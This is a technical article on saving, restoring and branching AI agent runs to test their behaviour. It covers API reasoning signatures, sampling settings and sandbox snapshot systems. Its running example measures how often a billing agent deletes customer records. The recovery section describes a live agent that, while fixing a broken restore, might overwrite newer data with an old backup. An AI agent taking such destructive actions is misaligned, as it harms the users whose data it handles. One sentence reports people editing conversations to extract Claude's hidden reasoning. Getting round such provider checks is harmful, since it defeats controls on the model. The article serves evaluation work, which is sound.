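Tool calls can change too. Suppose the model writes `{"cmd":"ls"}`. The server parses this into an object and may write it back as `{"cmd": "ls"}` on the next turn, with a space after the colon. The command is the same but the tokens differ. According to vLLM, some parsers also correct invalid tool calls, so the model's formatting mistakes disappear from its history.

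The largest changes probably come from the chat template, the code that joins the messages into one text. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two open models, delete any reasoning the model produced before the latest user message. This suits a chat, but some harnesses send terminal output as user messages, so the template deletes the reasoning behind each command once its output arrives.

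Engineers noticed these problems in reinforcement learning, where the training software has to evaluate the exact tokens that the model sampled. NVIDIA lists re-tokenisation as one of three causes of mismatch between training and generation probabilities. Prime Intellect, an AI company, wrote its own software to convert messages to tokens, partly to avoid template problems that had created redundant training data. According to vLLM, different splits show up "constantly" in practice and can make training unstable, but its article gives no rate. If a non-standard split occurred once in 5,000 tokens, the 20,000 tokens that the billing agent writes before turn 37 would contain about four such splits, with about a 2% chance of containing none.

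Branching is less sensitive to this drift than training is. If the original harness resent the whole message list at every turn, the server had already re-encoded the first 36 turns when the run reached turn 37. A branch that sends an identical request gives the model the same input tokens, provided the tokenizer and template haven't changed, so the drift does no harm. But if the original harness kept the generated tokens and the tester saved only text, the drift shifts the distribution of continuations. Running the branch on different serving software can also shift it, since one Llama model may have several templates.

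Saving the tokens avoids the problem. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's server can return the token IDs of both the prompt and the response. LMSYS describes a training framework, Miles, that keeps one growing list of tokens for each run and encodes only the new messages. Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-message marker, but its template puts a line break after the marker, so Miles still has to insert the line-break token. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its agent-training software that OpenAI's public API doesn't provide token IDs. A tester who uses that API can only resend the original request and rely on the provider to encode it the same way.

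### Reasoning that the tester cannot read

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they respond, and providers often hide it. Anthropic's API never returns the raw reasoning, according to the documentation page *Thinking*. The harness gets either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest Claude models. Each block of reasoning also has a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text. When the harness sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and restores the original reasoning to the context.

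Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning takes up space in the context even though the API doesn't show it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default when it isn't storing the conversation, and tells developers who manage the history themselves to resend every output item.

So the tester can restore reasoning they can't read. If the billing log contains all 36 responses in full, and the same account sends them to the same model, hidden reasoning doesn't prevent a restart from the end of turn 36 or shift the distribution. But a readable summary can't replace the encrypted copy. If the original field was empty, Anthropic ignores any text the tester puts there.

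Losing the encrypted copies can block a restart. Gemini 3 models reject a request if any step since the last user message lacks its signature. In the billing task, all 36 turns follow a single user message, so the check covers every one of them. Google provides a dummy signature that skips the check, intended for histories from other models or for tool calls that the model didn't generate. The request then succeeds, but the model continues without its earlier reasoning, which shifts the distribution of its outputs.

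The reasoning can also disappear without an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that for four Anthropic models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a reasoning block or a linked account can use it. If the billing tester sends the log to an outside auditor, the auditor's request will work, but the API will drop all the earlier reasoning.

Two models branched from the same saved moment may also start with different context. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. If Fable produced the first 36 turns, its branches start with the reasoning from those turns and Opus's branches start without it. A difference in how often the two models delete records might then come from the missing reasoning rather than from their judgment.

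Anthropic also restricts edits to the conversation history. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each reasoning block are unchanged. On four other models, it applies this check only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the check because people had been editing conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models.

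Because of the check, a request fails by default if the billing developer adds "never delete customer records" to the original instructions and branches from turn 36. The developer can ask the API to drop the affected reasoning instead, but then the branch has both a new instruction and a gap in its history, and either could change the deletion rate. A cleaner test leaves the history unchanged and appends the new instruction as a system message, which Anthropic supports. However, an instruction added after turn 36 may have a different effect from one present from the start. Anthropic's batch service drops the affected blocks by default, where the ordinary API would return an error, so a developer who submits 200 edited branches this way could lose the reasoning in all of them without noticing.

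Encrypted reasoning can fail for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports a fault in January that affected responses from an eight-hour period. Even after the fix, sending those responses to a different cloud platform could still cause errors. On OpenAI's forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* describes a server not returning the encrypted reasoning for responses it had already stored. Another user's report, *`store: false` breaks multi-turn computer-use*, describes errors after sending output items back exactly as received. Both OpenAI reports come from individual users, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults, but all three cases are a good reason to try resuming a short run before relying on a long one.

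### Starting in the middle of a response

Sometimes a tester wants to branch within a turn, for example just after token 94, where the two Django runs split. This is easy with an open model on the tester's own server, because the tester can feed in the context and the first 94 tokens of the response and have the model continue from there.

Testers can't resume a response partway through on Anthropic's current models, because the API rejects any request to Claude 4.6 or later that ends with a pre-written opening for the model's response. Hidden reasoning can't be resumed partway through either. The server sends the signature, which contains the encrypted reasoning, only at the end of a reasoning block, so a tester who interrupts the model before then has nothing the server could decrypt.

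When a response hits the length limit, Anthropic recommends sending it back followed by a new user message. The model then writes a new response to a longer context, so possible continuations have different probabilities than they would in an uninterrupted response. For these models, an exact restart is possible only between responses, which is enough for the billing tester.

### Sampling settings

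Providers increasingly fix the sampling settings too. Anthropic's newest models return an error for any temperature other than the default. Starting with the API version dated 21 October 2026, any request that sets the temperature fails on every Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five settings that cause errors, including sampling settings, pre-written openings and forced tool calls. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off.

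Fixed sampling settings don't change a branch's distribution, because the original run used the same settings. But a tester can't set the temperature to zero to try for an exact repeat, or raise it to make a rare failure more common. A missing seed does little harm, since each branch needs a new one anyway.

The newest Claude models also have a default top_p of 0.99. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 99%, and discards the rest. If three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 29.5% and 0.5%, the sampler never picks the third. A failure that must begin with that token therefore can't happen in the original run or in any branch. A tester who reran the same context on an open model without this limit would sample from a slightly different distribution.

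The effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, is easy to overlook. Anthropic writes the effort level and the reasoning mode into the prompt, so changing the effort from high to medium changes the context even if every message in the log is identical.

A logged setting may also never have taken effect. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores temperature settings for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A log that records a temperature of zero could therefore come from a run at the default temperature.

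### The model behind the name

A provider can replace the model behind a general name such as "gpt-5.1". A dated name, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", is safer because it identifies one version, but the provider can still change the hardware or serving software.

Providers also retire dated versions. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down that version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. After that, nobody without access to the weights will be able to restart a run exactly, however complete their log is. The tester could give the saved history to a newer model, but the result would show how the newer model behaves.

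### Compaction and tools on the server

Some providers shorten long contexts on their own servers. In OpenAI's API, compaction replaces earlier context with an encrypted item that the tester can save and resend but not read. Anthropic's API can summarise old turns or clear old tool results in its own copy of the conversation, so the tester's log may still contain text that the model no longer receives.

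Compaction doesn't prevent a restart if the tester has the compacted item and the settings. But if the tester resends the full history and the server compacts it again, the new summary may differ from the original, because a model writes it. If the original summary left out a warning that the customer table was live and the new one includes it, the branches will probably delete fewer records than the original run would have.

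Tools that run on the provider's servers are harder to restore. Suppose the billing agent uses the provider's code tool at turn 30 to write a list of duplicate customers to a file, then reads that file at turn 37 to decide which records to delete. The log may contain everything the code printed, but the file is on a machine that the tester can't snapshot. If the file is gone, the tester can't restart the run exactly. The agent gets an error instead of the list, and the deletion rate may fall for that reason alone. If no later turn needs anything on that machine, saving the printed results is enough.

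Searches leave a similar gap. The tester can resend the results the model has already received, since they are part of the context, but a new search at turn 38 may return different pages, as with any live service.

### What to record

For a run that someone may later want to branch, the tester should save:

- Every request body exactly as the harness sent it, including the instructions and tool definitions. If a request contains a link to an image or document, the tester also needs a copy of the file, because the provider may fetch something different next time.
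- Every response in full, with its encrypted reasoning and compaction items. Software that converts responses to its own format may discard empty fields or unfamiliar items, and an empty reasoning field can have a signature that the next request needs.
- The token numbers of each prompt and response if the server provides them, plus the tokenizer and chat template.
- The dated model name, API version, account and platform, and any intermediary that forwarded the requests.
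- The temperature and other sampling settings, the effort level, the reasoning mode and the rules for compaction. Defaults differ between models, so the log should include their values even when the harness didn't set them.
- The results of the provider's own tools. OpenAI has request options for including search sources, file search results and the output of code.

The tester should also save the number of input tokens that the provider reports for each request. If the first request of a branch has a different count from the original request for turn 37, the model received a different context, perhaps because the server dropped some reasoning. Equal counts are weaker evidence that the contexts match, because different tokens can give the same count. For example, "HAVING" is two tokens whether it is split into "H" and "AVING" or into "HAV" and "ING".

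## Which parts of a sandbox a snapshot must save

With complete request logs, the billing tester can rebuild the context for turn 37. But the model's next commands run in the sandbox, so the tester has to restore that too. Snapshot tools differ greatly in what they save. Some keep only the conversation, while others also save files, running programs or the entire virtual machine. How much a snapshot must save depends on the task. In one set of tests, restoring the conversation and files after a crash was enough for every bug-fixing task but for fewer than half of the command-line tasks.

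### Four depths of snapshot

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them by what each one restores. The shallowest systems save only the conversation and the harness's records, such as which steps are complete. LangGraph's saved points work this way. As with playback, the tester would have to restore the sandbox separately.

Adding files to the snapshot brings back the repaired script, but not necessarily the package, because many coding tools save only the project folder and package managers often install software elsewhere. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, copies the project folder after file changes and terminal commands. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, leaves out any file larger than 10 MB, so a large customer export would be missing after a restore. Neither tool saves running programs, so the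 database server would also be off.

Cline also lets a user restore only the files or only the conversation. This is useful for undoing a mistake, but it can create a state that never occurred. If the tester restored the files from turn 20 and kept the conversation from turn 36, the context would describe repairs missing from the script on disk.

A deeper snapshot also saves process state. CRIU, a Linux tool, freezes a group of programs, copies their memory to disk and can later restart them from the same point. It doesn't copy their files, so, as *DeltaBox* points out, a system that uses it needs a separate file snapshot. The two copies should come from the same moment, but a server could write to the disk between them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by keeping every program in the sandbox frozen until both copies are finished.

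The most complete snapshots copy a virtual machine's whole memory and disk, including its operating system, so the tester doesn't have to know which programs need saving. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, can start many new sandboxes from one such snapshot, which suits a test with 200 branches.

| What the tester saves | Edited script | Installed package | Running database | Login token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
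| Conversation only | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept if it appeared in the context |
| Conversation and files | Kept | Kept if the snapshot covers the whole disk | Off, with only the data on disk | Kept if the agent saved it to a file |
| Conversation, files and process state | Kept | Kept | Running, with its data in memory | Kept |
| Conversation and whole virtual machine | Kept | Kept | Running, with its data in memory | Kept |

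Even the most complete snapshot can't keep a login token from expiring. A virtual machine snapshot may also lack the agent's conversation, because many harnesses run outside the sandbox. In that case, the tester has to save the conversation separately, at the same turn as the snapshot.

Snapshots that include memory can be harder to reuse later. According to Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots*, a restore fails if the new sandbox has a different processor architecture, container image or sandbox software version, and that version can change when Google upgrades a cluster. A tester who wants to rerun the turn 36 branches next year should probably also keep an ordinary copy of the files.

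### Recovering with part of the state missing

In their work on Crab, Wu and colleagues interrupted 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried restarting them, restoring only the conversation, and restoring both the conversation and the files. The commands ran in the sandbox whether the model outputs were recorded or live.

| Recovery method | Solved with recorded outputs | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
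| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

With recorded model outputs, the agent repeats the commands from the original run regardless of what they return. If the restore lost a package that an early command installed, every later command that needs the package fails, and nothing reinstalls it. A live model can read the error message and reinstall the package, which probably explains why recovery from the conversation alone rose from 3 tasks to 14.

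A live model can also make a broken state worse by trying to fix it. Playback can finish the task without trouble if the recorded commands happen not to need the missing part, but a live model may notice that something is missing and, in trying to fix it, change things that were still correct. If the billing agent found the database server off, it might create a new, empty database or load an old backup over newer data. Wu and colleagues use such corrective actions to explain why recovery with files did worse with a live model.

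The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for repair, because a fall from 24 tasks to 17 could fairly easily be chance, while a rise from 3 to 14 is unlikely to be. But the incomplete restores clearly caused most of the failures, since the live model solved all 50 tasks when it started over.

Even a successful repair is a problem for the billing tester. If the agent spends turn 37 restarting the database, the branch may still finish the job, but it will include a turn that the original run would not have. The agent might also become more cautious after seeing that the server was down, or delete records while trying to rebuild the database. The deletion rate would then partly reflect the damage done by the restore.

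In a larger experiment, Wu and colleagues crashed the sandbox once during each of 100 solved tasks for each of three agents. This time they used only recorded model outputs. Crab restored the conversation, the files and any running programs that the task needed.

| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
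| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-Bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Saving files was enough on SWE-Bench because agents rarely start long-running programs there, and the benchmark grades only the final code change. Terminal-Bench runs its checks inside the agent's sandbox, so a task can fail because a server isn't running, even if every file is right.

Crab's perfect score shows only that the restored state worked for the recorded continuation of each task. The billing tester's 200 branches will include commands that the original run never used, and some of those commands could depend on state that the recorded ones didn't touch. Crab's method of deciding what to save is therefore stronger evidence than its score that its snapshots will work for branching.

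### How Crab decides what to save

Saving running programs takes much longer than saving files, so Crab tries to save only what has changed. It can't identify those changes from the tool calls. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Wu and colleagues studied, 60% of tool calls were shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` might print a number, rewrite a hundred files or start a server. Only 1% of the shell commands used the syntax that explicitly runs a program in the background.

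Crab watches the operating system instead. An intermediary program passes messages between the agent and the model, and a new request to the model indicates that the previous turn's commands have finished. Crab then checks for three kinds of change since the last snapshot:

- **Files.** A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the system calls with which programs create, write, rename or delete files. A system call is a program's request to the operating system.
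- **Programs.** Crab checks whether any program has started or stopped and is still in that condition. It ignores the short-lived programs that a shell starts and finishes within one command.
- **Memory.** Linux can mark each page of memory, usually a block of 4 KB, when a program writes to it. Crab reads these marks for the programs that are still running, and clears them after each snapshot.

Crab saves the files, the process state, both or neither, depending on what it finds. It does this while the agent waits for the model's response. If the snapshot isn't ready when the response arrives, Crab holds the response back so the next turn can't alter the sandbox during the snapshot.

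A restore combines the latest copy of the files with the latest copy of the process state. Suppose the billing agent starts the database at turn 30, edits the script at turn 35 and only reads files at turn 36. If the database's memory hasn't changed since turn 30, a restore to the end of turn 36 uses the process state from turn 30 and the files from turn 35.

Wu and colleagues reported that more than 75% of turns left nothing to save. The share was 87% for Claude Code, 75% for SWE-agent and 70% for iFlow-cli. Process state needed saving after 8% of Claude Code's turns, 5% of iFlow-cli's and almost none of SWE-agent's.

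Skipping a snapshot is safe only if Crab misses no changes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 2,063 hand-labelled turns. Crab flagged all 575 turns in which files had changed. It also flagged 34 others, mostly because it counts files that a turn creates and then deletes. It identified all 99 turns in which the process state had changed, with no false alarms. An unnecessary file snapshot wastes a few tens of milliseconds, while a missed change would corrupt every branch started from that point. However, all the labelled turns came from one agent on one benchmark.

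### A command that runs twice

Some agents, including Claude Code, run their harness inside the sandbox, and the harness's memory changes at almost every turn. If Crab counted those changes, it would have to save the process state nearly every time. It therefore excludes them when checking whether to take a snapshot, so a restore can combine an old copy of the harness with newer files.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a file named `foo`. The agent first writes "a" to the file. At turn 3 it runs

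`echo "b" >> foo`

which adds "b" to the end, so the file now contains "ab" (ignoring line breaks). Then the sandbox crashes. The latest file snapshot is from turn 3, but the latest copy of the harness is from turn 2. After the restore, the file already contains "ab", while the harness has no record of turn 3. It asks the model what to do next, gets the same command and runs it again. The file now contains "abb".

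Crab prevents this by logging every request and response. When the restored harness repeats an old request, Crab recognises it and uses the log to answer without contacting the model. An exact copy of the old response would make the harness run the append command again, so Crab sends a synthetic response that moves the harness forward without running the command. It does this until the harness has caught up with the files.

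Repeating a command isn't always harmful. If the agent had used `>` instead of `>>`, the command would have replaced the file's contents, so running it twice would have had the same result as running it once. In the billing task, setting a tax rate to 20% is safe to repeat, but adding a late fee to every unpaid invoice is not. A tester can't easily sort thousands of commands into these two groups, so it's safer to take the context and the sandbox from the same turn.

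### When files are enough

Liu and colleagues' system, SPROUT, saves the sandbox's whole disk after each turn, including packages and build results outside the project folder. It doesn't save memory or any other process state. To branch, it starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk and restores the context from the same turn.

This works because the harness requires every tool call to be a shell command that finishes before the agent continues, and it doesn't allow background processes. No program the agent started is still running when a turn ends, so anything that lasts from one turn to the next must be on the disk.

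The billing agent's database server breaks this rule. Under SPROUT's restrictions, the agent would need a database that works directly from a file, or a command that starts the server, runs a query and shuts the server down. The agent would also have to keep the login token in a file, because a variable set in one shell disappears when that shell closes. These restrictions have to apply from the first turn, because if the original run left a server running at turn 36, banning background processes in the branches won't restore it.

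SPROUT also worked on Terminal-Bench, where restoring files had failed for most of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiments. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, branching from file snapshots raised the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 89.9%. The two results are compatible because SPROUT's agents couldn't leave programs running, so there was no process state to lose. The benchmark versions and agents also differed, and SPROUT's branches began with a corrective turn written after seeing test feedback. This result therefore shows that agents can do useful work under SPROUT's restrictions, but it doesn't measure how accurate the restores were.

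Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, check for similar conditions instead of imposing them. Their system shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory and rebuilds them when the agent needs them again. It does this only if:

- the context and the record of progress are outside the sandbox;
- every program from the last action has ended, and the next action needs no earlier server, connection, shell session or interpreter;
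- all files that must last are in designated folders, which the system copies before the shutdown.

If any condition fails, the system keeps the sandbox running, as it would for the billing task because of the database server. The system is also more restrictive than SPROUT because it saves only the designated folders and rebuilds everything else from a standard image. A package that the agent installed outside those folders would disappear.

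### What later commands can observe

A snapshot must save any state that could affect the output of a later command. Let e be the original sandbox after turn 36 and e′ the restored one. Suppose that any sequence of commands would give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, in e′ as in e. The model begins turn 37 with the same context in both cases, so it has the same chance of choosing each command. The outputs, and therefore the contexts at the start of turn 38, also have the same probabilities. The same reasoning applies to every later turn, so the branch is faithful even if e and e′ differ in ways that don't affect any command's output. This assumes that the model and the outside services also behave as they would have in the original run.

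The commands include those the tester uses to grade the result. If the tester queries the database at the end to count deleted records, the snapshot must include the database, even if the agent never touches it again.

A restored sandbox is rarely equivalent to the original in every respect. A command that lists running programs gives a different result on a freshly started machine, and even a whole-machine snapshot leaves visible differences, such as the time on the clock. But a difference matters only if a command exposes it. Let δ be the probability that the original run, continued from turn 36, would include such a command. We can pair the original run with a restored one so that they stay identical until such a command runs, so the total variation distance between their continuations is at most δ. If 1 continuation in 200 would reveal a difference, the deletion rate in the branches can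 be wrong by at most 0.5 percentage points.

A tester can rarely list every command that 200 branches might run. Crab deals with this by saving every change it can detect, and SPROUT by limiting where changes can persist. Choosing what to save by hand is riskier. The tester might leave out a cache folder because the original run never read it, but one branch in ten might use it.

Two runs can also produce the same files through different steps. Liu and colleagues looked for saved states that new runs could reuse. Of 248 runs, only 2 matched a saved state when the match required an identical history of messages and tool calls, but 91 matched when it was based on the workspace files. Later commands might well behave the same in two sandboxes with matching files, but the model would have a different context and might choose different commands.

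### Effects that have already left the sandbox

None of the four depths includes the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* describes a restored run as a mixture of states from different times. The saved parts come from the time of the snapshot, the unsaved parts may come from some other time, and outside services are as they are now. If a branch refunds a customer through the payments service, restoring the sandbox doesn't reverse the refund. The next branch starts with no record of the refund in its database, even though the payments service has already made it.

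The systems handle effects outside the sandbox in different ways, and some only partly. SPROUT's runs on DeepSWE were offline, so they couldn't change any outside service. Its ban on background processes wouldn't prevent such changes by itself, because an ordinary command can send a payment and then exit normally. *L3M* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, says that rewinding restores files the system has logged but can't undo a web request or an upload to a shared code repository.

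Crab's guarantees cover the sandbox. When the harness runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the last snapshot and sends the command again. This is correct for files, since the snapshot predates the command. But if the command charged a card before the crash, sending it again could charge the card twice. Zhuang and colleagues avoid such repeats in the prefix by playing back recorded tool results, but their system restores only the files it tracks and loses everything in memory when it restarts.

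Guo and colleagues go further and try to undo changes outside the sandbox. Requests to a remote database pass through an intermediary, which saves the affected rows before the agent changes or deletes them. On a rollback, it reverses the changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the sandbox. It rejects any request it couldn't reverse. The prototype handles only database requests and assumes nobody else is changing the same data.

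This method suits branches that run one after another. Guo and colleagues block copied sandboxes from using any service that can undo changes but can't provide separate copies of its data, because one branch's changes would affect the others. Their rollback also leaves the conversation unchanged so that the agent can learn from the failed attempt. The billing tester would have to restore the context from turn 36 separately, or each branch would start with a record of the deletions made in earlier branches.

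## The cost of saving and restoring at every turn

A tester rarely knows in advance which turn they will want to return to, so it is safest to save the sandbox after every turn. This is practical only if a save takes much less time than a turn. Sandboxes built on virtual machines take about a second to save and half a second to restore. DeltaBox, which copies only what has changed, takes about 11 milliseconds to save and 2 to restore. Both are fast enough for the billing tester's 200 branches, since restoring is far quicker than rerunning the first 36 turns. The difference matters more in tree search, which may save and restore at every step.

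### Sharing files and memory until they change

The main way to save time is copy-on-write. Two copies share the same data until a program changes part of it, and then the system copies only that part.

Linux provides an overlay file system, which stacks several layers of files and presents them as one set of folders. Programs can write only to the top layer, so if a program edits a file from a lower layer, the system first copies the file to the top. In the billing task, the operating system's files might be in the lower layers and the repaired script in the top one.

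To take a snapshot, the system can make the top layer read-only and put an empty layer above it. Later edits go into the new layer, so the old layers keep the files as they were. To restore the snapshot, the system returns to the old layers and adds another empty one on top. Liu and colleagues share unchanged data between whole-disk snapshots in a similar way, so each snapshot needs extra storage only for the data written during that turn.

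A Linux program can duplicate itself in memory with a system call named fork. The copy shares each page of the original's memory until one of them writes to it, so even a large program can fork quickly. However, if a program runs several threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time), fork copies only the one that called it. Fork also can't duplicate a group of programs in one step, and the original has to stay in memory for as long as anyone might want to fork it again.

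CRIU, by contrast, can save a whole group of programs with their threads and open files. *OneBarrier* (2026) tested it on PostgreSQL, a database server made up of several programs that share memory. After the restore, the server was running and its data was identical byte for byte, which is encouraging for the billing agent's database. But writing memory to disk takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, according to *DeltaBox*, even when CRIU writes only the pages that have changed since the last snapshot.

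A virtual machine snapshot also has to copy the operating system's memory, much of which may be irrelevant to the task. A snapshot takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, according to E2B's documentation as cited in *DeltaBox*.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores a turn

DeltaBox takes advantage of how little one step usually changes. According to the November 2026 conference version of *DeltaBox*, a step in a tree search on coding tasks changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of files. With a gigabyte of each, that would be 122 MB of memory and 50 KB of files.

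In DeltaBox, part of the agent's software runs inside the sandbox as a worker program, which carries out the commands and keeps information in memory between turns. At the end of turn 36, a save would work like this:

1. The worker finishes its commands and waits, so no file is half-written.
2. The worker forks. The copy stays frozen as a template, while the original continues the run.
3. The file system makes its top layer read-only and adds an empty one.
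4. CRIU starts writing the template to disk in the background, as a fallback.
5. DeltaBox records which template belongs with which file layers. The snapshot becomes available only at this step, so a crash partway through can't leave an incomplete snapshot that someone might restore.

To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox stops the current worker, switches back to the file layers from turn 36, and forks the template. The new worker waits until both the files and the memory are in place. The template stays frozen so that it can be forked again for the next branch.

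Pairing snapshots of the worker's memory and the files keeps both at the same turn. If the memory came from turn 36 but the files from turn 38, the worker might overwrite a newer billing script on disk with an old version it held in memory.

Switching layers under a running program is difficult because the program may have files open. Standard Linux fixes the stack of layers when it attaches the file system, and changing the stack would mean closing those files. DeltaBox instead numbers each switch and records, for every file in use, the number that was current at its last lookup. If that number is out of date at the next access, the system looks the file up again in the new layers.

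A save takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, most of it for the fork. It happens while the agent waits for the model's response, so it doesn't delay the run. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds. Templates take up memory, and in one test memory use grew to 4.7 times its original size within 28 saves. DeltaBox can therefore discard old templates. Without a template, a restore uses the CRIU copy and takes 9.29 milliseconds.

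The fast method works only if the worker has a single thread and no other programs are running at the moment of the save. Otherwise DeltaBox restores from the CRIU copy, as it would have to in the billing task with the database server running. DeltaBox also saves only the files in the folder it manages for the task. If the agent installed its package elsewhere, all branches would share it, and a change made by one would affect the others.

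### Why open connections stay outside the template

Software that calls a model often keeps network connections open and runs background threads to manage them. Forking such a program is unsafe. The copy inherits the program's end of each connection, but the server still has only one connection for both. If two branches read from the same connection, each might receive part of a response meant for the other.

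Forking a program can also leave the copy waiting forever for a lock. A thread locks shared data while changing it, so that other threads can't interfere. If the program forks at that moment, the copy includes the lock but not the thread that would release it.

DeltaBox avoids both problems by keeping all model connections in a separate process that it neither forks nor saves. The worker exchanges short messages with this process through a local channel, which every restored worker can use without reconnecting. A model request can also continue during a save, because the separate process holds the response until the worker is ready.

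The same problem arises with any open connection to another computer. If the billing agent's worker had a connection open to the payments service, 200 forked copies couldn't safely share it. Moving the connection to a separate process would make forking safe, but it wouldn't undo a refund an earlier branch had made. *DeltaBox* leaves such effects to the remote service.

### Comparing the times

The table shows average times for the same recorded searches on SWE-bench tasks. Each search had 30 steps and included about 26 saves and 28 restores.

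| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CRIU with a separate copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| E2B, a virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, a virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying files and re-executing commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox's developers took all these measurements on their own server, including those for E2B and CubeSandbox, a sandbox from Tencent Cloud. The comparison favours DeltaBox somewhat, since its branches share one virtual machine and its operating system. E2B and CubeSandbox give each branch its own virtual machine, which isolates the branches better but takes longer. E2B spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent's software to respond after the machine resumed.

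Re-executing commands is slow even without calls to the model. Copying the files takes 4% of the 14.2 seconds, restarting the agent's software and reloading its data takes 45%, and rerunning the recorded commands takes 51%. The time spent rerunning commands grows with the number of turns, whereas DeltaBox takes the same time to switch to any earlier set of layers.

In complete replayed searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. DeltaBox can also fork many branches from one template at once, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per branch for up to 64 branches.

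### Forking a whole container or terminal

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that forks an entire running container. It builds on gVisor, an ordinary program that does the work of a Linux kernel. Because gVisor keeps its own records of every process, open file and local connection, TimeTravelContainer can duplicate all of them together and share the memory through copy-on-write.

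This avoids the main limits of fork. All threads and programs continue in the copy, as do connections between programs inside the container. If the billing agent's worker were connected to its local database, each branch would get its own worker and database, with a connection between them. The payments service would still be outside the container. TimeTravelContainer also runs without administrator rights, whereas DeltaBox needs an extra module in the virtual machine's kernel.

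Guo and colleagues tested it on Innovus, a chip-design program that holds gigabytes of data in memory. For one design, saving the program's state, starting a second copy and loading the state into it took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. These forks are much slower than DeltaBox's, but each one copies a whole container running a far larger program, and the times include the wait until the copy can answer a query.

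Sharing memory also allows more branches to run in parallel. After six copies of Innovus each made different edits to the smaller design, they used 12.2 GB in total, compared with 27.9 GB without sharing. The saving shrinks as branches change more of their memory. With the larger design, sharing saved 72% of memory just after the fork but only 34% after the edits.

Waypoint, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, saves the terminal session along with the files and programs. A shell (the program that runs typed commands) keeps the current folder, variables and background jobs from one command to the next, but many sandboxes start a new shell for every command. Waypoint keeps the shell open and combines it with overlay layers and CRIU. If the billing agent had stored its login token in a shell variable, the token would still be there after a restore.

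DAPLab also released StateFork, a common interface for saving and restoring sandboxes. A tester can write the branching code once and run it with Docker, virtual machines, gVisor or Waypoint.

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives early timings for Checkpoint-lite, which was later renamed Waypoint (DAPLab, *Waypoint*, 2026). Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds, regardless of their size. Saving a gigabyte of memory and files took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for CRIU with Podman, a container tool. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* uses CRIU with Podman to save browser sessions.

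DAPLab also tested Waypoint with live agents on Terminal-Bench. Choosing the best of 20 independent runs solved fewer than 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Tree search with Waypoint reached the same level in under ten minutes and then surpassed it. With snapshots of files alone, tree search did about as well as the 20 runs. Tree search did worse with a system that saved files and memory but not the full terminal session, which DAPLab attributes to slower saves and the missing terminal state. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Waypoint doesn't save remote services, and support for graphical programs is still planned.

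### What DeepSeek's log restored

DSec, the sandbox platform that DeepSeek uses to train and test its models, can run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. *DeltaBox* lists it in a comparison table as restoring state by replaying a log. DeepSeek's reports confirm that DSec used a log, but it didn't rebuild the sandbox from that log when recovering from an interruption.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a log of every command and its result. If a more urgent job interrupted training, the sandbox stayed as it was. When training resumed, DSec played back the recorded results of completed commands. The agent could then catch up without repeating a command that, for example, adds a late fee, but this didn't return the sandbox to an earlier turn. *DeepSeek-V4* also says the log can be used to reproduce any past session faithfully, but it doesn't explain how or report a test of it.

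Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that the log was necessary because the harness ran alongside the training software, so an interruption stopped the harness even though its sandbox survived. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness runs on DSec itself and also survives interruptions, so recovery no longer involves replaying the log.

DSec can also take incremental disk snapshots and start new sandboxes from them. A tester could branch from these, but the billing database wouldn't be running. When training pauses, DSec also saves the memory of virtual machines, to free memory and later resume the same sandbox. Huang and colleagues didn't time any of these operations in their experiments.

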